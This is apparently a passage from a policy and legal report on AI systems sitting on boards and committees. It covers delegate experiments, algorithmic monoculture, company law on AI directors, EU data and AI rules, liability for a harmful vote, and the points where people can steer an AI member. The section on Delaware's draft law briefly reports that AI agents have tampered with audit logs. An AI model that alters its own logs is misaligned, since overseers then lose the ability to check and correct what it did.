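The trades don't fit this explanation very well. Trades that players proposed with AI help created about as much value in the adviser games (3.20 points per trade) as in the delegate games (3.29), and their number was almost the same. Trades that players proposed without AI differed more, creating 2.68 points in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Good offers from delegates may have encouraged the other players to make better offers. But Zhu and colleagues concede that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the only help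 was a delegate they couldn't control. Time pressure also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for a proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to answer, which left less time to consider an adviser's suggestion.

The experiment gives better evidence about what people want than about what earns them the most. Board members who bring their own agents will probably insist on being able to overrule them. In the delegate games, the agents don't seem to have exploited people who didn't use them, since players who made all their own proposals earned slightly more than those who used the delegate. But everybody in a group had access to the same system, so the experiment can't show what happens when one member's agent is much better than the others'.

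### What members tell their own agents

An agent can represent a member only as well as the member has described what they want. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which members deliberately tell their agents too little.

Two members have to agree on a number, such as a budget. Each has an ideal figure, and each agent starts from the same default, which is its guess about what people in general want. The more a member reveals, the closer the agent's position gets to that member's ideal:

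agent's position = λ × member's ideal + (1 − λ) × default.

Here λ is 0 if the member reveals nothing and 1 if the member reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. A member loses more the further the decision is from their ideal:

member's loss = (ideal − decision)² + cost of revealing.

People spend time and give up privacy when they reveal information about themselves to their AI agents, and each further detail is a greater burden than the last. Complete disclosure would be infinitely burdensome, so nobody's agent represents them perfectly.

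Suppose two neighbours, Mina and Tom, send agents to settle the budget for a street festival. The agents' default is £5,000, but Mina and Tom both want £8,000. Moving an agent a fraction λ of the way from the default to what its owner wants takes the owner −ln(1 − λ) of effort in revealing preferences. This is one of the forms in the paper's simulations, and amounts are in thousands of pounds. Mina and Tom each reveal enough to move their agent two-thirds of the way, so both agents ask for £7,000 and that becomes the budget. The budget falls short of what both wanted because each saved some effort by relying on the other's agent to push it up.

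If Mina wants £8,000 and Tom wants £2,000, they reveal more, because each has to counteract the other. Their agents move eight-ninths of the way from £5,000 to what each of them wants, reaching about £7,670 and £2,330. The average is £5,000, the same as if the neighbours had stated their wishes in person and split the difference. In this model, members who disagree can therefore get a more faithful result from their agents than members who agree.

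A member whose views are close to the default can gain from using agents. If Tom wants £5,000, which is the default, he doesn't need to reveal anything to his agent. Mina, who still wants £8,000, moves her agent about 81% of the way from the default to her figure, and the budget is about £6,200. In person, they would have settled on £6,500, which is further from what Tom wants.

The members in this model hold back information but never lie. In practice they might lie as well, because they can move an average towards the figure they want by exaggerating. If three neighbours want £2,000, £5,000 and £8,000, the average is £5,000. If the third tells their agent to ask for £14,000, the average rises to £7,000. The other two then have a reason to exaggerate downwards. The group could remove this temptation by choosing the middle figure, which is £5,000 whether the third neighbour asks for £8,000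 or £14,000.

The agents' shared default can affect a decision even when nobody lies. Mina and Tom both wanted £8,000, but the default made their budget £1,000 lower. Two agents with the same default can therefore move a decision in the same direction, much as one AI shared by the whole group would, even if each works for a different person.

In the model, members are still better off sending agents, despite the less accurate decision, if the fixed burden of taking part in person is high enough. This condition may fit a long planning process better than a yes-or-no vote. The model has only two equally important members and a single number to decide, and the agents don't discuss it with each other.

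### A single AI or several representatives

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI with individual representatives in drafting policy. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. They asked 746 people in the United States to help divide AI safety budgets, each among four priorities. A budget on AI and privacy, for example, could favour limits on government surveillance or people's ownership of their data.

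Every participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, a single AI interviewed the participant, combined the answers with four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf with agents representing four simulated people, while a separate AI drafted the budget. In the third, the participant joined the discussion in person, alongside four agents.

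On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction with the single AI at 6.1, with the representatives at 6.9 and with taking part themselves at 7.6. By these ratings, the representatives closed a little over half of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person. Anthis and colleagues report that they closed 68% of it, which matches the results of a longer questionnaire. The representatives closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

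These ratings show that people like having their own agent, but not that the agents wrote better budgets. Participants never discussed budgets with each other, and when asked to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, they were evenly split. People also changed their minds slightly less when an agent spoke for them, so they may have learned slightly less. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves.

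Participants wanted their agents to advocate strongly for them. Their preference for using representatives over taking part in person was stronger when the researchers had made their agents less cooperative. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They randomly varied each agent's instructions, its place in the speaking order and the model it ran on. They then measured how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, or if they spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Relying on structured arguments rather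 than personal stories made no significant difference.

A member can therefore gain influence through their choice of model and instructions without having a better case. But honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones, so lying to one's agent may help less in a discussion than with a simple average.

Individual agents also preserved less disagreement than one might expect. The researchers first asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, in 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, and the agents agreed at the earliest possible point every time. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the task was a budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. A planning group that sends agents to negotiate a statement of principles may get a text that everybody accepts because it settles very little.

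The planning group could try to make the contest fairer by giving everybody the same model, limiting the length of messages and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how many times each agent may speak, but nobody has tested whether this evens out influence. Giving everybody the same model also gives them the same default and many of the same errors. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's default positions as they debated. Using different models would help protect the group from shared errors but could give some members an advantage over others, so the group can't fully have both fairness and protection from shared errors.

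### When many bodies use the same AI

Copying within a committee makes its votes less informative. Something similar can happen across committees that never meet, if they all consult the same AI. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which means one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and never breaks down. The paper models firms that compete to hire from the same candidates.

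Suppose two companies each need a finance director, and Ana, Ben and Cal apply to both. Ana is worth 100 points to either company, Ben 20 and Cal nothing. Each company ranks the applicants. A coin toss decides which company picks first, and the other takes the highest remaining name on its own list. A ranking normally puts Ana first, Ben second and Cal third, but sometimes it wrongly puts Ana last. Each company's own panel makes this mistake 40% of the time, independently of the other's. An AI makes it only 20% of the time.

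| How the companies rank | Average value to the first company | Average value to the second company | Neither hires Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own panel | 52 | 52 | 16% |
| The first uses the AI, the second its own panel | 64 | 48 | 8% |
| Both use the same AI | 50 | 50 | 20% |

Each company does better with the AI, whatever the other company uses. It gets 64 instead of 52 if the other uses a panel, and 50 instead of 48 if the other uses the AI. Both therefore adopt the AI, and each gets 50 instead of the 52 it would have got if both had kept their panels. When the AI overlooks Ana, neither company hires her, because both work from the same list. The company that picks first hires Ben, and the other hires Cal. With separate panels, Ana goes unhired only if both panels overlook her, which happens in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4).

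Two different AIs would do even better if their mistakes differed. If each overlooks Ana 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both overlook her only 4% of the time, and each company gets 58 points on average. The companies would still do better than with their own panels as long as the second AI repeats fewer than 80% of the first one's oversights.

Different models seem to make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from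 different developers.

The 60% figure can't be applied directly to the hiring example. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the companies need to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. On a yes-or-no vote, two wrong models always agree. Some test questions also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people too. Still, the study gives boards little reason to assume that buying from a different supplier will give them an independent opinion. The models it covered have since been replaced, so a body that depends on this independence should test candidate models on its own past cases.

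Monoculture can cause trouble even when the bodies don't compete. Suppose ten town councils check the same building contractor, which has falsified its accounts. If their checks are independent, one council may well notice the problem and warn the others. If they all use the same AI and it misses the problem, no council has a reason to warn the others.

A shared system has advantages too. It can treat similar cases alike across councils, and once somebody finds a mistake, the supplier can correct it everywhere. The second advantage holds only if somebody is still checking the system by other means.

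### Maia at Mubadala and beyond

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, has an AI called Maia on its investment committee. At Davos, the fund's deputy chief executive, Waleed Al Muhairi, called it "an AI member" of the committee (The National, *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests*, 2026). He said it summarises proposals, checks whether valuations are plausible and now also presents the case against investing.

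The committee's members share one AI, Maia. Its job is to argue against proposals, which might help members resist an early consensus. Al Muhairi said Maia had made Mubadala a better investor, though he conceded that it makes mistakes. He gave no example of an investment it had stopped and didn't say that it has a vote.

Semafor's *Abu Dhabi boardrooms more open to AI oversight than Fortune 100* reports that Mubadala has also sold an AI governance monitor to three other companies, according to Aidan Millar, the fund's head of AI enablement. The product is white-labelled, so buyers can present it under their own name. It isn't clear whether the monitor is a version of Maia, or whether Mubadala has invested in the three buyers.

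White-labelling can hide the fact that several boards use the same AI model. A director who sits on two of these boards might see two systems with different names reach the same conclusion and take this as independent confirmation. Boards would need to know which model and instructions each system uses to judge how much weight to give the agreement.

The effect could be more serious if an investor put its own AI on the boards of the companies it owns, because an investor is supposed to notice when a board has made a mistake. If both rely on the same system, the investor may well approve a bad acquisition for the same reasons as the board. The AI could also give the investor access to confidential discussions, unless the company controlled what the system could pass on.

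### AI and shareholder votes

Large investors vote on directors, executive pay and mergers at thousands of companies a year. Many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. In January 2026, one of America's largest financial institutions announced that it would replace these firms with an internal AI system to guide its votes. Sadowsky (2026) discusses the change from a company director's viewpoint in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*.

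She argues that the AI moves human judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it. Somebody still has to choose the model and the data, and decide how much each factor counts and when a person may overrule the result. Companies can see these choices less easily than a proxy adviser's published policy.

In an opinion piece, Sadowsky imagines a board chair who shares a name with an executive from an old scandal. An AI that scans public information confuses the two people and marks the chair's company as a risk just before an election of directors. The company finds out only from the election result, and it has no analyst to call. Mistaken identity is a plausible error for a system that combines filings, news and web pages.

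The damage depends on how many investors make the same mistake. Suppose ten funds each own 6% of every one of 3,000 companies, and all the other shareholders support the chair. The chair loses only if at least nine funds, which together hold 54% of the shares, vote against. Now suppose each fund's AI wrongly rejects 2% of chairs, or about 60. If the funds' errors are independent, a chair will almost never lose because of them, since nine funds would have to make the same mistake. If all ten funds use the same AI with the same data and instructions, they will reject the same chairs, and about 60 will wrongly lose their seats.

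Proxy advisers already created some risk that shareholders would vote alike, because a few firms dominated the market and many investors followed their recommendations. An investor that builds its own system may therefore make voting more diverse. However, if investors replace those advisers with systems that run on the same few models and read the same public documents, their votes could become more alike, even though each investor believes it has formed its own view.

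An investor's AI is also a shared AI for everyone whose money the investor manages, and these clients may disagree about executive pay or climate policy. Anthis and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Fulay and colleagues to use AI representatives in shareholder voting. A fund could, for example, give each client an agent and divide its votes according to what the agents report. Clients would have to tell their agents enough to be represented accurately, and few are likely to spend much time explaining their views on subjects like executive pay.

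## Who may legally sit and who answers for the decision

A fund that consults its clients' AI agents still casts the votes itself, but an AI can vote as a company director only if company law allows it. Delaware, the United Kingdom and Germany have different rules on who can be a director, but none of them allows an AI.

### Who can be a director

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". This excludes AI systems and other companies. A company can add its own qualifications for directors, such as owning shares, but can't drop this one. The rule matters beyond the state because 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated in Delaware in 2022, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

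British law is looser. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the section's official explanatory note, any legal person, including another company, can be a director as long as there is also one human director. A board of one human and four companies is therefore lawful.

An AI still can't take any of those four other seats. It isn't an individual, and it isn't a legal person, because no British law lets AI systems own property, owe duties and be sued in their own name, as companies can. The registration rules also exclude it, because a company has to give the registrar a date of birth, nationality and home address for a human director, or a principal office and legal form for a corporate one, and an AI has neither set of details.

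German law is stricter than Delaware's. Section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act, in the English translation on the legal database juris, allows only "a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions" on the management board, which also rules out children. Section 76(1) requires the board to manage the company on its own responsibility, so even an all-human board could not lawfully promise to do whatever an AI recommends. German stock corporations also have a supervisory board, whose members must be natural persons too.

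These rules apply to directors, which many decision-making bodies don't have. Under section 141(c), a Delaware board committee that exercises the board's powers must consist of directors, so an AI can't be a voting member. But a company can usually give an AI a vote on a committee of managers that decides which investments to propose, if people with the necessary authority then approve the result. A residents' association or a festival committee can mostly write its own rules. Lawyers in Kazakhstan dispute the legal effect of SKAI's vote on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund.

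### Relying on an AI without handing over the decision

Directors can't check everything themselves, so the law lets them rely on others. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects a director who relies in good faith on an outside expert, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

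An AI's output doesn't fit this list well. The part about outside experts covers "any other person", and an AI isn't a person in law. Bana and Julka report that some legal scholars would treat AI output like an external expert's advice anyway. The comparison helps in judging whether a board took care, because the board should check either adviser's track record and what information it had. But a human valuer, unlike an AI, can lose a licence, has insurance and usually answers to a professional body. An AI can also give a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

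A board can avoid much of this uncertainty by having a person review the AI's work before it reaches the directors. If the finance chief checks the AI's valuation, corrects it and presents it as her own report, the directors are relying on an officer, which the statute clearly allows. If she forwards it unread, they have less protection, even if the records show it as her report.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, grossly negligent in approving its sale. They had approved it at a meeting of about two hours, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and hadn't read the merger agreement. The court rejected their claim to have relied on a report, partly because they hadn't asked the chief executive how he had arrived at the price. Directors who accept an AI's price without asking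 what it is based on would be in a similar position.

British directors may also take advice, but section 173 of the Companies Act requires them to exercise independent judgement, and section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. Bana and Julka conclude that directors can't delegate their duties to an AI, although a board may use an AI that isn't fully explainable. Directors must oversee how the company selects, tests and uses the system, and challenge its answers.

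Directors can, however, delegate some decisions to software. A board can let it approve small purchases within a budget, as it might a purchasing manager, provided that the board sets sensible limits, watches the results and can withdraw the permission. It can't delegate a decision that the law reserves for the board, such as approving a merger. Company law therefore allows an AI to decide many small matters alone, but not to vote alongside the directors on large ones.

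### Routes around the bar

In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) argues that American law should allow AI directors to serve alongside natural persons, with full decision-making authority. She proposes three ways to work within the existing rules until then: a power of attorney, a company that acts as the AI's legal shell, and bylaws that delegate decisions to the AI.

A human director could use a power of attorney to authorise the AI to act in her name. However, Delaware's courts have long refused to let directors vote by proxy, because the company is entitled to the judgement of the director it elected. American agency law also generally treats software as its user's instrument, not as an agent, so the vote would legally be hers anyway. If she instead attended every meeting and voted as the AI told her, her votes would count, but she would have given up the judgement that the law requires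 of her, and she would be liable for mistakes she hadn't tried to find.

Using a shell company to give an AI a board seat looks more promising in Britain. An operator could set up a company, commit it to following the AI, and have a board appoint it as a director. The shell company would owe a director's duties, and a court could order it to pay damages. British law allows this if the board also has a human director, while Delaware requires every director to be a natural person. But a shell company with £100 in its account couldn't compensate anybody, and a British one needs a human director of its own, who would answer for following the AI carelessly.

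Section 87 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* may close this route by requiring every director of a British company to be a natural person, subject to exceptions that ministers can make. The government has brought the rule into force only for limited purposes, and section 155 still applies. If the rule takes full effect, appointing a shell company as a director will be void and an offence unless an exception applies.

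Bylaws that require a Delaware board to follow an AI would probably fail. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, only the statute or the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can take powers away from the board. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the state's Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw because it could have forced directors to make payments even when their duties to the company forbade it. A bylaw that required them to buy whatever an AI recommends would have the same fault. The certificate can transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons", which might include the AI's operator but not the AI. The operator would take on the board's duties along with its powers.

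British law gives companies more freedom here. A director doesn't breach the duty of independent judgement by acting as the company's constitution authorises, so a clause allowing directors to follow an AI would be more likely to be upheld. Directors would still owe the duty of care.

A Delaware bylaw could still give an AI considerable power without a seat, because section 141(b) allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority. Suppose a board has seven human directors, and a motion needs four votes if the AI supports it and five if the AI opposes it. The results are the same as if the AI were an eighth member and every motion needed five votes out of eight. The AI is decisive in 35 of the 128 ways the seven directors can vote, and each director is decisive as often as the AI. A court might object that this effectively gives the AI a vote. But the rule is easier to defend than an order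 to obey the AI, since only people vote and each can follow their own judgement.

### The case for artificial fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interests, as a director does for a company. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes changing the law so that an AI can be a fiduciary. Under the proposal, as Heminway (2026) describes it in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, the AI would serve as an independent director, meaning one without ties to the company's managers. AI directors would always be a minority on the board.

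Li begins with the faults of human boards. Managers may pursue their own interests, directors who are independent on paper may be the chief executive's friends, and boards vary widely in quality. An AI has no career to protect and no social ties.

She would replace the natural-person rule with a minimum number of human directors, and have the law set an AI director's term of office, voting rights and contract renewals. Shareholders could sue it. The duty of care would cover the quality of its training data and whether its output met a set standard. The duty of loyalty would require the people who build it to be impartial and the AI to keep the company's secrets.

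Li's proposal builds on an older one by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who would let companies hire a firm to act as their board. In Oxford Law Blogs (2017), Bainbridge argues that limiting boards to natural persons prevents companies from trying this. Their version works better than Li's when something goes wrong, because a service firm has money, a reputation and other clients to lose. A shareholder who wins a case against an AI director gets nothing unless somebody has given the AI assets or insurance.

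Li herself considers many objections, including biased data, opaque reasoning, the loss of human moral judgement and the risk that human directors will give the AI's opinion too much weight. Heminway credits her with suggesting specific technologies and practices to address them but remains unconvinced, and wouldn't recommend an AI director to the boards she advises. The claim that an AI director would be independent seems the weakest part of Li's case. If managers choose the supplier and decide whether to renew its contract, the supplier has a motive to build an AI that agrees with them, whether or not the AI has interests of its own. Li's rules on impartial coders and renewals are meant to deal with this, but they require someone to oversee an AI whose own job is oversight.

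Heminway also asks how different Li's artificial fiduciary would be from the general AI tools that directors already rely on. The legal difference is large, since a tool has no vote and no duties, but the practical difference could be small. The tool may also have had less testing than the artificial fiduciary.

### Public bodies and decisions about individuals

A councillor has to win an election, and the law that creates a licensing panel or an appeals board normally specifies who can sit on it. Public bodies are therefore more likely to use an AI to score people's applications than to give it a seat, and European law limits what officials may do with the scores.

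Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Some countries add their own limits. A German authority, for example, can issue a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and the authority has no discretion in the matter.

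Suppose a town's housing committee asks an AI to score 200 applicants for 10 flats, then approves the 10 with the highest scores. The committee might think Article 22 doesn't apply because people made the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant roughly how it calculated scores but wouldn't disclose the details, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

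The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

In the town's case, the ruling means that the committee's signature may not be enough. If the committee approves the AI's top ten every time, the score probably is the decision, and an outside firm that supplies the score may itself have to comply with Article 22. The town is in a better position if the committee reads the files, has the authority to depart from the ranking and sometimes does. The Court didn't say how heavily a committee can rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It also ruled on a score that one organisation sold to another,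 so its reasoning may not apply in exactly the same way to a committee that runs its own system.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing. If an AI votes as an ordinary member alongside six people, and three of them vote with it, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, because six people took part. If the six people tie first and then hand an applicant's case to the AI, the result is the same but the last step is entirely automated, so a cautious committee would have a person break the tie. Article 22 doesn't apply to a choice between a playground and a car park, because that isn't a decision about an individual.

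The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets public benefits, a job, a promotion or a loan. An AI that advises a board on a merger normally wouldn't be among them. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They need to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
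- stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The organisation using the system has a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Giving a high-risk AI a vote probably conflicts with this. If its vote counts automatically and decides a benefits application, the members who disagree can't override it. The committee would need another rule letting people set the AI's vote aside, which would make the AI an adviser whose advice the committee records as a vote.

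Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

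### A harmful four-to-three decision

Suppose a dairy company has six human directors and has also given an AI a vote. A laboratory test on a batch of soft cheese is unclear, and a second result is due in three days. The AI misreads the first report and votes to sell the batch now. Three directors also vote to sell and three vote to wait, so the motion passes four to three. Forty customers fall ill, and recalling the cheese costs the company £5 million.

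In law, the vote was probably three to three. The AI wasn't a director, so its vote didn't count, and the motion failed. Section 161 of the *Companies Act 2006* can validate the acts of a director whose appointment turns out to have been defective, but it covers "a person acting as a director", and everybody knew that the AI wasn't one. The customers can still sue the company for selling them unsafe food, whether or not the board had properly approved the sale.

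The AI's vote can take legal effect only if a human director adopts it. The six human directors might have agreed beforehand that if they tied, one of the opponents would switch to the AI's side. The legal result would then be four human votes to two. The director who switched would be in the worst position, since she would have voted to sell cheese she thought might be unsafe.

The three directors who voted with the AI can't defend themselves by saying that it made the decision, because the vote was four to three and any one of them could have kept the cheese off the shelves by voting no. They have a good defence if they read the laboratory report, asked about the AI's record on such reports and made a reasonable mistake, but not if they read only the AI's summary.

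Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company, or shareholders acting for it, would have to bring the claim. The standard of care varies by jurisdiction. Delaware courts require gross negligence, and most large Delaware companies have a clause in their certificate of incorporation that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. British directors have to exercise reasonable care. In Germany, directors have to prove that they were careful, and those who weren't are jointly liable.

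A recorded dissent would normally protect the three who voted against. It wouldn't help them much if they had earlier agreed to give the AI a vote without testing it, or if they knew that dangerous food was on its way to the shops and did nothing more.

The operator may be the company itself, in which case its own staff configured the AI. If the operator is an outside firm that gave the AI an outdated guide to laboratory codes, the company can sue that firm for breach of contract or negligence. But suppliers usually limit their liability by contract. If the limit is one year's fee of £50,000, the company can recover at most 1% of the £5 million.

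In Britain, an operator could also become a shadow director, someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to following. Section 170(5) of the *Companies Act 2006* then applies directors' duties to the operator as far as they can apply. One bad vote wouldn't prove that the operator was a shadow director, but years of the board obeying the AI might. The operator would reply that it gave professional advice, since the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* keeps an exception for directors who act on such advice. Whether an AI's output counts as its operator's professional advice is an open question.

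The developer of the underlying model is the furthest from the decision. A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. The customers would still have to show that the AI was defective and that the defect made them ill, although the obvious defective product is the cheese. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it doesn't cover the company's £5 million.

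| Who | Likely claimant | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Customers who fell ill | Whether the cheese was unsafe |
| Directors who voted to sell | The company or its shareholders | Whether they informed themselves and used their own judgement |
| Directors who voted to wait | The company or its shareholders | Whether they tested the AI before giving it a vote, and what they did afterwards |
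| Outside operator | The company | Its mistakes in setting up the AI, and the limits in its contract |
| Developer | Customers, or the operator under a contract | Whether the model was defective and caused the harm |

### Is anyone to blame?

The customers in this example would probably get compensation, but that wouldn't settle whether anybody deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines may leave nobody to hold responsible. The machine can't bear blame, and it is fair to blame people only for what they could predict and control, but even the makers of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do.

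The argument is weaker for a board than for a machine that acts alone. Directors can know that an AI will sometimes misread a report without being able to predict exactly how. The directors chose to give it a vote, and three of them voted the same way it did. If they were careless in giving it a vote or in casting their own, they are to blame for that.

A gap in responsibility remains when everybody was reasonably careful. The developer might have warned its customers to check technical documents, the operator might have tested the AI on 500 old reports, and the directors might have read the test results. People accept an accident without a culprit more easily when a storm sinks a ship than when a board votes to sell bad cheese, because they expect anyone who votes to have reasons and be able to defend them. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener suggests that a person can volunteer to answer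 for such a decision. A director could agree beforehand to answer for the AI's votes by explaining to customers why the board trusted it and helping to put things right, without pretending to have been at fault.

Delaware is considering making the AI's own company liable instead. A draft of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a type of company called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI as its manager and a single owner. It could make contracts, sue and be sued. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs the software company Norm Ai, presented the plan in Fortune (2026). They argue that a legal identity provides a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. They also recall Nay's earlier claim that the law in several states doesn't clearly prevent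 an AI from running a company with no person in charge.

Section 81-103 of the draft presumes that an AI knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A victim therefore wouldn't have to prove the AI's state of mind. In the dairy's case, these presumptions would make the AI's mistake look deliberate, because it had the laboratory report and the illness was foreseeable.

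The owner wouldn't normally pay for the AIC's debts if the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, unless the owner used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or knowingly or carelessly let it go beyond its stated purpose. Critics fear that this lets people profit from an AI and leave its victims with an empty company. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reports that the law professor David Hoffman warned of "outsourcing liability", and that Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wants to define where liability lands, not to shield anybody from it. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor that the legal form could protect powerful AI companies and their investors.

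The shield may also protect owners less than its critics fear. Jenkins (2026) notes that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts that it would work as intended. One reason for doubt is that the Delaware General Assembly draft requires the owner to keep paying in enough money for the AIC's assets to exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and lets creditors enforce this. Suppose the minimum is $1 million, the AIC has assets of $2 million and no other debts, and a court orders it to pay $10 million. Read literally, the draft then requires the owner to add more than $9 million, so the shield would barely limit the owner's liability. But another section frees the owner from the AIC's debts, and a court would have to reconcile the two.

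Companies also stay honest for reasons other than money. Fasken points out that people in a company worry about their jobs, reputations and consciences, and about prison, and that an AI has none of these worries. The draft relies on the AI's own logs to establish what happened, although AI agents have recently tampered with audit logs. The two people who wrote the plan also have interests of their own. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* observes that one is the official who would run the scheme and the other is the founder of the firm building it. The legislature may take up the bill when it returns in January 2027.

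### People who take the blame for machines

A law that always holds a human responsible may blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

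One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over at the hardest moment. This is easy to forget once a report has listed their errors.

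The person most at risk of being blamed for an AI's recommendation is often a junior one. Suppose a dairy's board asks a quality manager to "review" an AI's recommendations, but gives her ten minutes for each and expects her to approve nearly all of them. If she approves the sale of cheese that makes people ill, the minutes will show her signature. The board may blame her because she could in theory have stopped the sale, even though it decided how little time she had.

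Directors have less claim to this sympathy. Unlike the pilots, they choose the system, set the terms of its use and can insist on waiting three days for a test result. A director who says the AI misled her still has to explain why she relied on it. The label fits better where a majority imposed the AI on her, or where the operator changed the system between meetings without telling the board.

Someone should be responsible for supervising an AI, since otherwise Matthias's responsibility gap would return, and it makes sense to match that responsibility to control. The quality manager should answer for what she could have found in the ten minutes she had, and the directors should answer for giving her so little time. Article 26 of the AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring that overseers have authority and support. A company can check whether its own overseer has them by looking at how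 often she has rejected the AI's recommendations and what happened to her afterwards.

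## Who controls an AI member

People can match responsibility to control only if they know who has control. Anyone who wants to change a human director's vote has to persuade, pressure or replace the director. An AI member's vote can also change because somebody edits one sentence of its instructions or leaves a document out of its papers, and the other members may never find out.

### Where people can steer the vote

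Suppose a town's budget committee has given an AI a vote and is about to decide whether to close a branch library. At each of these points, somebody could push the AI towards closure without arguing for it at the meeting:

| Control point | Who could steer the vote | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whoever tests the candidate systems and picks one | The test questions and every candidate's answers |
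| Training data | The model's developer, and whoever chooses the committee's documents | A dated list of what went in and what stayed out |
| Standing instructions | The operator | Every version, with the name of the person who changed it |
| Papers | The clerk, and the officials who write the reports | An exact copy of what the AI received |
| Conversion into a vote | Whoever puts the question and records the answer | The full output of every run, beside the recorded vote |
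| Model updates | The developer, and the operator who installs them | The version behind each vote, and both versions' answers to the same cases |
| Suspension and removal | Anyone who can switch the AI off, and whoever appointed it | The time, the reason and any draft vote |

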